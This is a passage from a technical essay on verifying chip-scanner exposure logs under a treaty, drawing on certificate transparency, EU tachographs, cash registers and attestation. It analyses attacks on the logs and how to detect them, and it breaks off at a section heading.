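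Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four involved inconsistent heads. None of the causes listed is deliberate fraud by an operator, so the failures show how well outsiders catch accidents, but not how well they would catch a state trying to deceive them.

Many of the failures happened because logs issued inclusion promises faster than they could add certificates. In March 2025, overloaded databases left entries out of one of DigiCert's logs for days. Internal alerts began on 20 March, but staff took no action until 31 March. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) attributes the delay to too many alerts, gaps in training and unclear responsibility. Chrome retired the log.

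### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Newer logs add a certificate to the tree before they return a promise. They also store the tree as fixed files instead of in a database, which makes them cheaper to run. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) says that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. The newer logs can still fail. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records that a software bug put incorrect data into one of them at two entries, and that its operator retired it in September 2025. The example scanner could likewise release a signed record only after adding it to the tree and saving the new head.

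Chrome is also preparing certificates that cannot exist outside a log. Under the plan in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), an authority signs the head of a tree that may cover millions of certificates, and the browser receives a short inclusion proof. Production use should begin in 2027. A certificate checked on its own will need at least two signatures, one from the authority and one from a recognised mirror of its log, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026). Inspectors could likewise reject any log head without enough witness signatures.

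### Opening a sample of the records

A chip plant won't publish its exposure records, but it could publish log heads and show an inspector only a few records. After the host publishes a head, the inspector picks record numbers at random, and the host supplies those records with their inclusion proofs. If the host worries that the inspector will pick a particular customer's lots, both sides can derive the numbers from a public random value issued after the head.

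An inclusion proof can leak a little about the neighbouring record. The proof for record 504 contains *M*(503), so somebody who could guess everything in record 503 except the reticle could hash the record with each possible reticle until one matched. To prevent this, the host should add a random 32-byte value to every record before hashing, and reveal the value only for records it opens. If the host chooses these values, a rigged signing unit can't use them to secretly send out data.

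If *k* of *N* records are false and the inspector opens *s* of them, the chance that he opens at least one false record is close to

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*s*

For a year of the example scanner's log, this gives:

| False records | 1,000 opened | 10,000 opened |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 61% | More than 99.9% |
| 8,000 | More than 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Opening 1,000 records reveals about 0.1 per cent of the log. If the host falsified every exposure of a wafer, 80 false records might conceal a single finished wafer. But if the agreement counts only exposures with R-17, and each wafer needs one, the host could conceal 80 finished wafers by changing 80 records. A sample of 1,000 would miss all 80 changed records 93 per cent of the time.

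A single large lie is even harder to find by sampling. If the host lowered the cumulative exposure count by 100,000 between two records, the inspector would probably open neither. To prevent this, each hash in the tree can also cover the number of fields in the records below it. *M*(501–502) would include the counts 100 and 100, and the root of the eight-record tree would show 800. To hide 100,000 fields, the host would have to understate the totals of branches containing at least 1,000 records. Opening any record in those branches would expose the mismatch, so a sample of 1,000 would again detect the lie 61 per cent of the time.

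The figures in the table also assume that the inspector recognises any false record he examines. He will recognise it if the host changed the record after publishing the head, because no inclusion proof will match that head. If the record was already false when the host logged it, its proof will be valid, and he needs other evidence, such as the wafer.

### TSMC's record of its chips

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, nacicankaya makes a similar proposal for finished chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, would put its chips' identifiers in a Merkle tree and publish only a new root after each batch. It could reveal individual entries to inspectors with clearance. An insider who helped smugglers could then no longer delete chips from the production database undetected. nacicankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC has a record of all the AI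 chips it made.

These identifiers could help check an exposure log. They typically encode the lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it, and the plant burns them into fuses that nobody can reset. If an inspector buys a chip from lot B, wafer 1, he can ask the plant to open every exposure of that wafer, including record 504. A missing record would show that the log is incomplete. Treitz's analysis of web logs supports this kind of check. It found that comparing the logs' promises with their contents removed the need to trust the operators. Exchanging heads did not, because every reader may have the same incomplete tree. But an inspector can't buy chips that the host keeps in its own data centres.

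TSMC also needs a way to prove that a chip's identifier is not in its tree. It could sort each batch by identifier and open the two neighbouring entries that the chip would have appeared between.

Publishing a hash fixes what a company claimed on a certain date, whether or not the claim was true. nacicankaya concedes that TSMC's original record could be fraudulent but considers this far-fetched, because somebody would have had to plan secret production before governments wanted it. That argument is fair for chips made years ago but much weaker for a scanner under a treaty, because the host would know from the first wafer that inspectors would rely on the log. If the host relabelled a reticle, the tree would preserve the false record. Early publication still forces the host to commit to any false record before it knows what other evidence the inspectors will find.

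Web logs have the same limit. Laurie and colleagues rely on domain owners to spot false certificates, because each owner knows which ones it requested. A plant's outside customers could check their own lots the same way, but a host that makes limited chips for itself has no outside customers. Browsers also refuse certificates that no log has promised to include, whereas a chip from an unlogged wafer works as well as any other.

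## Lorry tachographs: why signing cannot show that nothing ran unlogged

A delivery is worth the same to a haulier whether or not the lorry recorded the trip. Drivers in the European Union may normally drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). A tachograph in the cab records when the lorry moves and who is driving it. A company that wants its drivers to drive for longer is in much the same position as a scanner's host, since it owns the vehicle and usually has it to itself. Digital tachographs, in use since 2006, protect their records with signatures, but cheats can interfere with how the lorry's motion is measured before the record is made, so the device may sign a record showing the lorry at rest while it is being driven on the motorway.

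### From the gearbox to the signed record

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets out how a modern tachograph works. A motion sensor on the gearbox or axle sends pulses to the vehicle unit, a box in the cab with a clock, a memory and slots for two drivers' cards. If the unit receives more than one pulse a second for at least five seconds, it treats the lorry as moving and records the driver as driving. Drivers can select work, availability or rest by hand only when the lorry is stopped. An officer who downloads the records receives a digital signature with them.

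A workshop pairs the sensor with the vehicle unit so that the unit can check where its pulses come from. The European Commission also requires the sensor to store the date of its first pairing and the serial number of that first unit. A sensor taken from another lorry would therefore still hold the record of its first pairing. A scanner's signing unit could be paired with a light sensor in the same way.

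The unit also logs "events", which the regulation defines as abnormal operation that "may result from a fraud attempt". Most of these events have an obvious counterpart on a scanner.

| Tachograph event | What triggers it | Counterpart on a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply interruption | The sensor or unit loses power for more than 200 milliseconds | The signing unit or light sensor loses power |
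| Motion data error | Data from the sensor stop or fail an authenticity check | The link from the exposure hardware fails |
| Vehicle motion conflict | A satellite receiver contradicts the motion sensor | Two light sensors disagree |
| Time conflict | The unit's clock and satellite time differ by more than a minute | The signing unit's clock and an outside time server disagree |
| Security breach attempt | Anything else affects the security of the sensor or unit | Somebody opens the housing |

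The tachograph's clock has to keep running for up to 12 months without outside power, so the unit can show when an interruption happened and how long it lasted, but not how far the lorry went in the meantime. If the example scanner's signing unit lost power for eight hours, the log would show that at most 960 wafers could have run unlogged, but not how many actually did.

### What officers have found

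EU governments report their checks to the European Commission every two years. The *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) covers 2021 and 2022, when officers stopped 3,564,138 vehicles and found about 1.53 million offences at the roadside. In the accompanying staff document, the Commission attributes 6 per cent of these, or about 92,000, to manipulation and misuse of the tachograph. In the previous two years officers stopped more vehicles but found about 54,000 such offences, 4 per cent of the total, so the rate roughly doubled from 13 to 26 per 1,000 vehicles stopped.

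These figures don't reliably show how common tampering is. They combine tampering with other misuse, and one vehicle can account for several offences. Officers also don't stop lorries at random. Roadside offences of all kinds ranged from 0.24 per 100 working days checked in Bulgaria to 44.67 in Slovenia. Slovenia's rate had been 2.69 two years earlier. Drivers' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much, so the way officials check or count presumably did. Manipulation and misuse made up 39 per cent of roadside offences in Malta, but Malta stopped only 22 vehicles. The Dutch share of 35 per cent is more informative because it comes from nearly 27,000 vehicles.

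Officers who visited companies' premises found 192,810 offences involving the recording equipment, up from 26,926. This total includes both faulty and manipulated devices. Part of the increase may come from the Netherlands, which checked over nine times as many drivers at premises as before. Such offences made up 53 per cent of the total there.

None of these counts includes manipulation that inspectors missed or could not prove. In 2016–17 Britain's vehicle standards agency carried out 223,000 roadside checks and found 440 offences in foreign vehicles, according to Transport Operator's *‘Undetectable’ tacho cheating by foreign operators* (2017). The agency suspected manipulation in another 400 foreign lorries it had stopped, but the fraud was too sophisticated to prove.

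Officers continue to find new cases. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reports two arrests in Spain in November 2026, after a roadside inspection. In the latest EU figures, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081 between the two reporting periods, and the number of devices for reading the records fell from about 13,000 to 8,336. Since July 2026 the rules have also covered vans above 2.5 tonnes on international trips, according to the European Labour Authority.

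The European Parliament's *Road transport* (2018), a summary of the Commission's figures for 2015 and 2016, reports officers' concern that fines for missing records were much lower than fines for driving too long. A driver who had driven too long could therefore save money by having no record. EU rules have classed missing records as a very serious infringement since 2017. A treaty on chip production should penalise a missing log at least as heavily as the worst violation it could have recorded.

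### Adding a second source

Since June 2019 new vehicles have had a "smart" tachograph, which compares speed readings from the motion sensor and a satellite receiver. Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018), in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*, tested the comparison with several hours of data from three vehicles. It worked despite missing data, delays between the two signals and simple manipulation. A cheat would now have to falsify both signals so that they agree, which is harder but not impossible.

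A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, also records border crossings automatically, and the vehicle's position during loading and unloading. It uses authenticated signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite system, to make a false transmitter easier to detect. According to a Commission regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this authentication was still in public testing when the second version was due, so the first units had to be transitional.

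The official counts are not yet enough to judge how well these checks work, because only 2 per cent of the vehicles stopped in 2021 and 2022 had a smart tachograph, and its second version was not yet in use.

More cross-checks also mean more false alarms. Trans.info, a transport news site, reports that Italian authorities have fined drivers for a missing satellite signal under a rule meant for manipulated or broken tachographs. Italy's interior ministry says the cause in many cases is only a temporary anomaly. If a scanner's two light sensors gave conflicting readings, the sensible response would be to inspect the scanner and impose penalties only if the inspector found something wrong.

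Evidence from outside the tachograph can help more than examining its records more closely. Commercial Motor's *Drivers' hours falsification* describes how British examiners use vehicle tracking data, which companies often collect to get cheaper insurance. If tracking data shows a lorry in Leeds while its tachograph shows it parked in Dover, the tachograph record is false, though its signature may be valid.

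### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the example scanner finishes record 503 at 04:11:30 and record 504 at 08:12:00. It may have stood idle for four hours, or it may have exposed 480 wafers with reticle R-17 by a route that bypasses the signing unit. Each finished wafer needs 80 exposures, so that is enough for six finished wafers, or 2,190 a year if the host does it every day.

The signing unit computes the log from three things: the data that reach it from the scanner, *x*; messages from outside such as nonces and time-stamp tokens, *q*; and its own stored state, *s*. In symbols,

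*L* = *F*(*x*, *q*, *s*)

The 480 wafers add nothing to *x*, and *q* and *s* are the same in both worlds, so the log *L* is the same too. If the unit uses random numbers in its signatures, the bits may differ, but each possible log has the same probability in both worlds. Any test of the log would therefore raise an alarm just as often when the scanner stood idle as when it ran secretly.

The same point holds for an inspector who thinks in probabilities. His odds after reading the log are

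odds after = odds before × *P*(*L* | secret running) ÷ *P*(*L* | idle)

The two probabilities are equal, so the odds do not change. If he put the chance of secret running at one in five before he opened the log, he should still put it at one in five afterwards.

Each mechanism gives the same result in both worlds:

| Mechanism | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Hash chain | Record 504 contains *h*(503) |
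| Monotonic counter | It rises from 503 to 504 |
| Cumulative exposure count | It rises from 50,300 to 50,400, for a wafer with 100 fields |
| Time-stamp tokens | 24 tokens, from 04:20 to 08:10, all for *h*(503) |
| Nonce sent at 06:00 | A fresh answer that gives 503 as the latest record |
| Witnesses | All of them hold the same log head |

A counter in the exposure hardware could include the secret wafers, and record 504 would then show 98,400 fields instead of 50,400. To hide them, the host would have to bypass that counter too.

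The host also needs free time on the scanner to expose unlogged wafers. Even one between records 503 and 504 would delay 504 by half a minute. If the log shows a wafer every 30 seconds around the clock, and the scanner cannot work any faster, there is no time for unlogged ones. But the inspector has to know the true top speed. A host that secretly raised the scanner's speed from 120 to 130 wafers an hour could expose 240 unlogged wafers a day while the log still showed 120 an hour.

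### Sales that never reach the till

Cash registers provide a second example. If a waiter takes cash without entering the sale, the register's chain, turnover and signatures remain consistent. Austria's ban on features that bypass the signing device does not prevent this, because the waiter bypasses the whole register.

Tills cannot count sales that were never entered, so tax officials use other checks. Germany has required electronic tills to sign their records since 2020, but its officials may still watch a shop's tills and make test purchases without identifying themselves. Auditors also compare a restaurant's purchases with its recorded sales. If a pizzeria bought enough dough for 10,000 pizzas and recorded 7,000, the owner has to account for the difference. These practices don't reveal how much money goes unrecorded, but they show that the authorities do not treat a signed log as complete.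 Inspectors could similarly compare a chip plant's exposure logs with its records of electricity, laser pulses and spare parts.

### Heartbeats and idle time

Signed "no exposures" messages from an idle scanner are called heartbeats. At one a minute, the four quiet hours would contain 240 heartbeats, and the next wafer would be record 744. This adds little to the log, since a working scanner would have produced two records a minute.

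The heartbeats rule out the possibility that the host switched off the signing unit during the quiet period and ran the scanner without it. An outage would cause a missing heartbeat or, if it was too short for that, would still show up in the chip's count of restarts. But if the host leaves the unit on and exposes wafers by another route, the unit sends the same 240 heartbeats as it would if the scanner were idle.

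Adding data to each heartbeat helps only if the data come from a source the host cannot control. An "idle" status from the scanner's own software is only a signed claim by the host. A reading from a sealed light sensor is better evidence, provided the host cannot cover the sensor or divert the light.

Scanners stand idle at times even when the host is hiding nothing, but they are among the most expensive machines in a plant and their owners want to keep them busy, so an inspector would have reason to ask about four idle hours every day. A treaty could let him visit during idle periods without warning. If the host used one idle period in ten for secret production, 20 visits during randomly chosen idle periods would have an 88 per cent chance of catching it. This assumes that he reaches the scanner before anyone can stop the machine, and few plants would find it easy to accept such fast access.

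### Proving which software ran

Software attestation can rule out some kinds of secret running. As the scanner's computer starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip combines the hashes in a register:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old), hash of the program)

The inspector sends a nonce, and the chip signs it together with the final value of *R*. If *R* matches the value for the approved software, the computer loaded that software and nothing else in the measured sequence. If inspectors have read the approved source code and found that it records every exposure, a version with a hidden switch to turn off logging would give a different value. This check is valuable because changing the software is probably the easiest way to run a scanner unlogged.

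The host can still use a different computer. A scanner contains many processors, and a second controller wired to the light source and the wafer stage could run the machine while the approved software sat idle on the first. The attestation would still be correct. The same is true if somebody bypassed a sensor, because the approved program would receive no sign of an exposure and record none. EU rules require security certification for a tachograph's vehicle unit, motion sensor and cards, but certifying the parts does not prevent someone from attaching another device to the lorry.

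Attestation does not cover periods when the computer was off, either. The host could shut the computer down at 04:12, use the second controller until 08:11 and restart the approved software. The chip's restart count would rise by one, showing that the computer had been off but not what the scanner had done in the meantime. Somebody could also alter a program after it had loaded without changing *R*.

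### Making the light depend on the signing unit

An agreement can rule out unlogged exposures only if every path that can fire the light passes through the signing unit. Inspectors must be able to confirm this physically, because no log can show it. Every exposure then changes the data that reach the unit, so a scanner that made an extra exposure no longer produces the same log as one that did not.

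In an immersion scanner, the light comes from a pulsed laser that fires when it receives an electrical trigger. The signing unit could sit on the trigger line and reserve the next record number before letting through the pulses for one wafer. This goes further than Haber and Stornetta's telephone switch, because the inspector would also check that no second trigger line exists.

A host can switch off a passive light sensor and keep printing unlogged, just as a lorry can still drive when its tachograph has no power. With a gate, cutting the unit's power stops the laser, and the host loses the example scanner's output of 120 wafers an hour.

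The host might run a cable around the gate or bring in another laser. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the wiring with the manufacturer's drawings, note the serial numbers of the main parts, and seal the panels and connectors. They could also disconnect the signing unit and ask the plant to print a test wafer. If the scanner prints it, there is another path, but a failure to print would not rule one out, because the host would not use a hidden path in front of an inspector.

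EU rules take a similar approach to lorries. At a tachograph's periodic inspection, a person has to check that nobody has attached a manipulation device. But a workshop can examine a gearbox sensor far more easily than inspectors can examine a whole scanner. The inspectors would need ASML's confidential drawings, and for a Chinese-built scanner they would have to rely on drawings from the host's own industry. Engineers also open the scanner for repairs, and each time they break a seal, an inspector has to be present or examine that part again.

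The test-ban seismometers needed no gate, because the host could not stop the ground from moving. A gate covers only the scanner it is fitted to, so a host could make unlogged exposures on a second, undeclared scanner while the first one's log remained complete and accurate.

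## The mechanisms combined on one scanner

None of the systems described so far would be enough for a scanner by itself. They differ in who might cheat, and in what somebody outside can confirm:

| Case | Who signs | Who might cheat | What fixes order | What fixes time | Who holds outside copies | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban stations | A sealed unit at the station | The state around it | Frame numbers | The station's clock and prompt arrival in Vienna | The data centre in Vienna | Periods when the station is cut off |
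| Austrian cash registers | A chip card, which signs what the register sends | The shopkeeper | Serial numbers and a hash chain | The register's clock | Customers, and officials with a zero receipt | Sales that nobody enters |
| Computer audit logs | The logging computer | An intruder | A hash chain and changing keys | The computer's clock | A server or notary, if there is one | Events after the break-in |
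| Trusted chips | The chip | The computer's owner | A monotonic counter | A clock that can repeat times after a power cut | Nobody | Data that never reach the chip |
| Time-stamping services | The service | A client, perhaps with the service's help | Links between certificates | The service's clock | Other clients and newspaper readers | Documents written early or held back |
| Safeguards cameras | The camera | The state that runs the plant | A picture counter | The camera's clock | The IAEA | A false scene in front of the lens |
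| Web certificate logs | The log's operator | The operator or a certificate authority | A Merkle tree | Dated log heads | Monitors and witnesses | Certificates that no log contains |
| Lorry tachographs | The vehicle unit | The haulier or driver | Dated entries | The unit's clock, checked against satellites | Officers who download the data | Driving that the motion sensor misses |

A state can search the premises of shopkeepers and hauliers and fine them, but if the scanner's host is a state, no higher authority can make it hand over a log. The inspector can only report to the other parties to the treaty, who will want evidence they can check themselves. That favours public-key signatures over shared keys, and witnesses in several countries over a single notary.

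Owning the building also gives the host time and privacy to tamper with the signing unit. *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) sets out what a user needs before trusting an unattended instrument that measures spent nuclear fuel. The instrument must be secure and sign all its data, somebody must control its surroundings, and its inputs may need signatures too. On a scanner, the host controls the surroundings. Unlike a shopkeeper, the host may also have influence over the telephone company, the electricity grid and the nearest time-stamping service.

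Only the seismic stations and the cameras were built to withstand tampering by a state, and both keep the sensor close to the signing key. A scanner is too big for this arrangement, so the design below relies on the gate on the laser's trigger line.

### One record

The signing unit should set each record's number and time itself, because the host can change the scanner's software. A draft of Germany's cash register rules, the *Kassensicherungsverordnung*, gives this job to the till's security module. The unit should also finish one record before the next wafer starts, as BMF, Austria's finance ministry, requires of registers and their sales. Record 504 would then look like this:

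| Field | Content | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool number | The scanner's serial number | 16 |
| Serial number | 504 | 8 |
| Counter, before and after | 503, 504 | 16 |
| Cumulative exposure count | 50,400 | 8 |
| Wafer and dose data | Production, lot B, wafer 1, reticle R-17, 30 mJ/cm², 100 fields | 64 |
| Time, start and finish | 04:11:30, 04:12:00 | 16 |
| Public random value | A hash of two states' beacon values for 04:11 | 32 |
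| Previous hash | *h*(503) | 32 |
| Signature | ML-DSA-65, over all the fields above | 3,309 |

The serial number and the counter normally agree. They differ after an inspector replaces the unit, because the new chip's counter starts from its own value while the serial number continues.

The signature takes up about 95 per cent of the record. It uses ML-DSA, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* sets its size. By default the signer uses fresh randomness for each signature, and a rigged unit could replace that randomness with a message readable by anyone who knows the private key. The message could be up to about 3,200 bytes long, compared with about 32 for ECDSA. NIST also permits a version without fresh randomness, but advises against it where an attacker might measure or disturb the device, and a host would have plenty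 of time to do either. The host's best protection is still to make sure that the unit receives only the fields in the table.

### Checkpoints and inspections

Every ten minutes, whether busy or idle, the unit sends a checkpoint. It contains the log head, the root of a Merkle tree over all the records, the record number, the exposure count and the time. Five witnesses in different states receive it, and inspectors accept a head that four of them have signed. Two time-stamping services in rival states also date the checkpoint, and once a week the parties print a head in their official gazettes. An idle unit writes a heartbeat every minute.

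An inspector watches the unit create record 0 and notes its public key. At each later visit he works through nine steps:

1. He examines the seals, the wiring and the serial numbers of the main parts, and compares them with the drawings and his earlier notes.
2. He sends the unit a nonce and keeps the signed answer, which also enters the log as a zero record.
3. He copies the log up to that record. His computer checks every signature, previous hash, serial number, counter step and exposure count.
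4. He compares the log with the answer from his last visit and with every checkpoint that the witnesses hold.
5. He checks that each checkpoint arrived on time, and that the tokens and public random values agree with the dates in the records.
6. He lists every restart, missed checkpoint and broken seal, and applies the rules for gaps.
7. He watches the scanner run at full speed for ten minutes and confirms that the exposure count rises by 2,000.
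8. He has the scanner print a random pattern of fields on his own wafer, and compares the wafer with its record.
9. He disconnects the signing unit and asks for another test wafer. The laser should not fire.

Ninety days of records take up about 900 megabytes, which a laptop can check in minutes. The physical steps will take much longer.

### One week on the scanner

Suppose the log starts at midnight on Monday and the scanner runs at full speed whenever it has power. (A real one would need time to recover after a power cut.) These are the true values, before the host touches anything:

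| Time | Serial number | Cumulative exposure count | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:05 | 4,570 | 457,000 | The power fails |
| Tuesday 16:05 | 4,571 | 457,000 | The unit writes a start-up record |
| Wednesday 22:00 | 8,161 | 816,000 | The night shift begins |
| Thursday 06:00 | 9,121 | 912,000 | The night shift ends |
| Thursday 24:00 | 11,281 | 1,128,000 | The host copies the unit's storage |
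| Friday 12:00 | 12,721 | 1,272,000 | The host restores that copy |
| Friday 14:00 | 12,722 | 1,272,000 | The unit writes a start-up record |
| Saturday 09:00 | 15,003 | 1,500,000 | The unit answers a remote challenge |
| Saturday 15:00 | 15,723 | 1,572,000 | The inspector sends a second challenge |

Tuesday's power cut is genuine. The inspectorate first notices that the twelve checkpoints due from 14:10 to 16:00 are missing, so the deadline check fails. The other evidence is consistent with a power cut. The unit had reserved number 4,571 for the next wafer and uses it for the start-up record instead. The restart count has risen from 12 to 13, and the exposure count has not changed. A battery kept the unit's clock, tamper switches and light sensor running, and the sensor detected no pulses. The inspector can also ask whether neighbouring buildings lost power. He closes the case with no wafers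 missing.

The following night the host runs 960 wafer passes, enough to finish 12 wafers at 80 passes each. It then deletes the records and says the scanner was idle. In the log it hands over, record 9,122 follows record 8,161 but contains *h*(9,121) and a previous counter value of 9,121. The exposure count rises by 96,100, although the wafer has only 100 fields. The witnesses hold 48 checkpoints from those eight hours, and the log has none of the heartbeats an idle scanner would have produced. The checks on the hash, serial number, counter, exposure count and checkpoints all fail. The inspector knows how many passes are missing but not which reticles were used, so he should count all 960 as R-17 until the host produces the original records.

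On Friday the host tries a rollback. It stops the scanner after record 12,721 and restores the storage it copied at midnight, hoping to erase the records of 1,440 wafers. The restored data end at 11,281 but the counter stands at 12,721, so the check inside the unit fails, the unit does not sign, and the gate stays shut. The host puts the newer data back at 14:00. The inspector sees two hours without checkpoints and a start-up record with a restart count of 15. The previous start-up record had a count of 13, so the unit must have started once in between without writing a record. The host has lost two hours of production without erasing any records.

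If the host had also managed to lower the counter, the unit would have continued from 11,282. At 12:10 it would have sent a checkpoint for record 11,302, and the witnesses, who already held one for record 12,721, would have refused to sign it.

At 15:00 on Saturday an inspector remotely requests the latest log head. To hide the 720 wafers it has printed since nine o'clock, the host sends back that morning's answer. The signature is valid, but the check fails at once because the nonce is old. The record number is also suspiciously low, since the 14:50 checkpoint had already reached 15,703. If the host sends no answer, the inspector learns less but can treat the silence as a gap.

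### Every attack against every mechanism

In this table, "Chain" covers the hash links, serial numbers and exposure count. "Yes" means the mechanism can reveal or block the attack by itself. The last column assumes all the mechanisms are in use, with a checkpoint every ten minutes.

| Attack | Signature | Chain | Counter | Checkpoint | Time stamp | Nonce | Gate | Wafers still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
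| Alter a record | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Delete from the middle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Reorder records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Insert copies of old records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Cut off the end | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Cut off the end and destroy the unit | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 20 |
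| Restore an old copy of the unit's storage | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| Replay an old answer | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Slow the unit's clock | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0, with up to 20 of uncertain date |
| Rewrite old records with a stolen key | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 20 |
| Show two logs, using a stolen key | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 20 |
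| Sign false new records with a stolen key | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Up to 2,880 a day |
| Give a reticle a false label | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Up to 2,880 a day, counted under the wrong reticle |
| Print without the signing unit | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | 0 if no path avoids the gate, otherwise 120 per idle hour |

Checkpoints reveal more of these attacks than any other mechanism and are among the cheapest. Detecting the three attacks with large numbers in the last column requires physical evidence, such as a test wafer, a chip bought on the market or a second controller found behind a panel.

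The example scanner's figures are realistic for an EUV machine of a few years ago. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that one ASML machine averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day over a week in June 2022. ASML specifies throughput for wafers with 96 fields. The newer NXE:3800E now handles 230 wafers an hour, up from 220, according to ASML's *Transcript video Q1 2026* (2026). On that machine, 38 wafers could fall between two checkpoints, compared with 20 on the example scanner.

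### What the log costs

The unit signs 2,880 records and 144 checkpoints a day, which takes about five minutes at ten signatures a second. The complete records take up 10.1 megabytes a day, of which their signatures account for 9.5. That adds up to 3.7 gigabytes a year and 74 gigabytes over 20 years, which fits on a memory card. With 64-byte ECDSA signatures, the records would need only 0.7 megabytes a day, but they could be forged once somebody built a large quantum computer.

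A checkpoint is about 3.4 kilobytes, and after 20 years of records its consistency proof adds at most 0.8 kilobytes. Sending a checkpoint and its proof to five witnesses every ten minutes uses about 3.1 megabytes a day, an average of 280 bits a second. The unit receives roughly another 3.5 megabytes a day in the witnesses' signatures and the two time-stamp tokens, which it should store with the log. Even sending every record to the inspectorate as it appears would take less than one kilobit a second.

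So a plant can't reasonably refuse a log because of data costs. Inspectors' time will cost far more, and so will every hour the scanner is idle because it can't obtain a signature.

### Honest gaps

Scanners stop often. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML's newest type of EUV machine was available 84 per cent of the time in July 2026. ASML wants 90 per cent by the end of the year and 93 per cent eventually. At 90 per cent, a machine is down for 876 hours a year. The example scanner could make 105,120 wafer exposures in that time, enough for 1,314 finished wafers.

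The signing unit must therefore keep running while engineers repair the scanner. If it sends heartbeats throughout, and its sealed light sensor detects only the pulses for recorded test wafers, the downtime does not count as a gap. Gaps occur when the unit or its link stops, or when somebody opens a seal.

Nobody has published failure rates for signing units on scanners, so the rates in the next table are assumptions. The fleet is the 314 EUV machines in the ASML document that TechSpot reported on.

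| Cause | Assumed rate for each machine | Alarms a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails for more than ten minutes | Once a month | 3,768 |
| The unit loses power or restarts | Four times a year | 1,256 |
| A repair breaks a seal | Twice a year | 628 |
| The signing unit fails | Once in ten years | 31 |
| Total | | 5,683 |

That is about 16 false alarms a day. Counting missed checkpoints instead of outages would produce many more. The fleet sends 45,216 checkpoints a day, and about 1,500 of them would miss their deadline if its links did no better than the 96.6 per cent that the test-ban network achieved in 2025.

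Some signing units would fail even if they were all well made. ESARDA, the European association for research on nuclear safeguards, wants surveillance devices to work without failure while the inspector is away, for example for three months (*Containment and Surveillance*, 2021). If each signing unit failed once in ten years on average, about eight of the 314 would still fail in any 90 days.

If the inspectorate looked for machines with unusually many outages, it would catch only a careless host. Suppose an honest machine loses its link at random, 12 times a year on average. The chance of 24 or more outages in a year is then about 0.15 per cent. In a fleet of 314, one honest machine would reach that number roughly every two years, so a host that faked six extra outages a year would not stand out.

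### Rules that make an outage useless

A limit on total downtime would not be enough. According to Coyne and colleagues, the test-ban network's radionuclide stations may be down for at most seven days in a row and 15 days a year. If the example scanner could run unrecorded for 15 days, it would make 43,200 wafer exposures, enough for 540 finished wafers.

A better rule is to accept late records but count missing ones against the host. The inspector assumes that the scanner spent any unexplained gap printing R-17 at top speed, and subtracts those wafers from the plant's allowance. For an eight-hour gap, the inspector subtracts 960 exposures, or 12 finished wafers. The host can't have printed more than that, so it can't gain from the gap, provided that the inspector knows the scanner's true top speed. An honest plant with one such gap in ten years would lose allowance equal to only about 0.01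 per cent of the scanner's capacity.

What counts as an explanation depends on the kind of gap:

| Gap | May the scanner run? | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Yes, for up to 240 wafers | The stored records fit the checkpoints before and after |
| Power cut | No | A start-up record, an unchanged exposure count, no light pulses and intact seals |
| Repair that breaks a seal | Test wafers only, each with a record | Unbroken heartbeats, and an inspector who attends or examines the part afterwards |
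| Failed signing unit | No, until a spare takes over | The old records fit the last checkpoint, and a separate exposure counter has not moved |

The separate counter in the last row follows an Austrian rule. BMF requires a cash register to keep updating its running turnover total when the signing unit has failed.

The limit of 240 wafers guards against a host that cuts the link, prints for a week and then destroys the unit. The unit counts the records that no outside party has acknowledged and shuts the gate when the count reaches 240, which takes two hours at full speed. If link failures last an hour on average and their lengths vary at random, about one in seven will exceed two hours, and the fleet would have about 510 stoppages a year. A 24-hour limit would prevent nearly all of them but would let a host print 2,880 wafers without outside acknowledgement. Plants could avoid most stoppages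 by installing a second link, which would need little bandwidth to carry checkpoints.

Plant owners will reasonably object that this lets foreigners stop production. If the gate needed acknowledgements from four of the five witnesses, any two could stop the scanner by refusing to reply. The gate should instead need only two. At least one honest witness would then hold a copy, provided no more than one is dishonest. Four witnesses would have to refuse before the scanner stopped.

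With these rules, software can close most alarms without anyone travelling. If it closed 99 per cent of the link failures and restarts, about 50 a year would remain, plus the 31 failed units. That is one unexpected case every four or five days across the fleet. Inspectors would also have to deal with the 628 repairs, most of which they could plan for.

### Replacing the units

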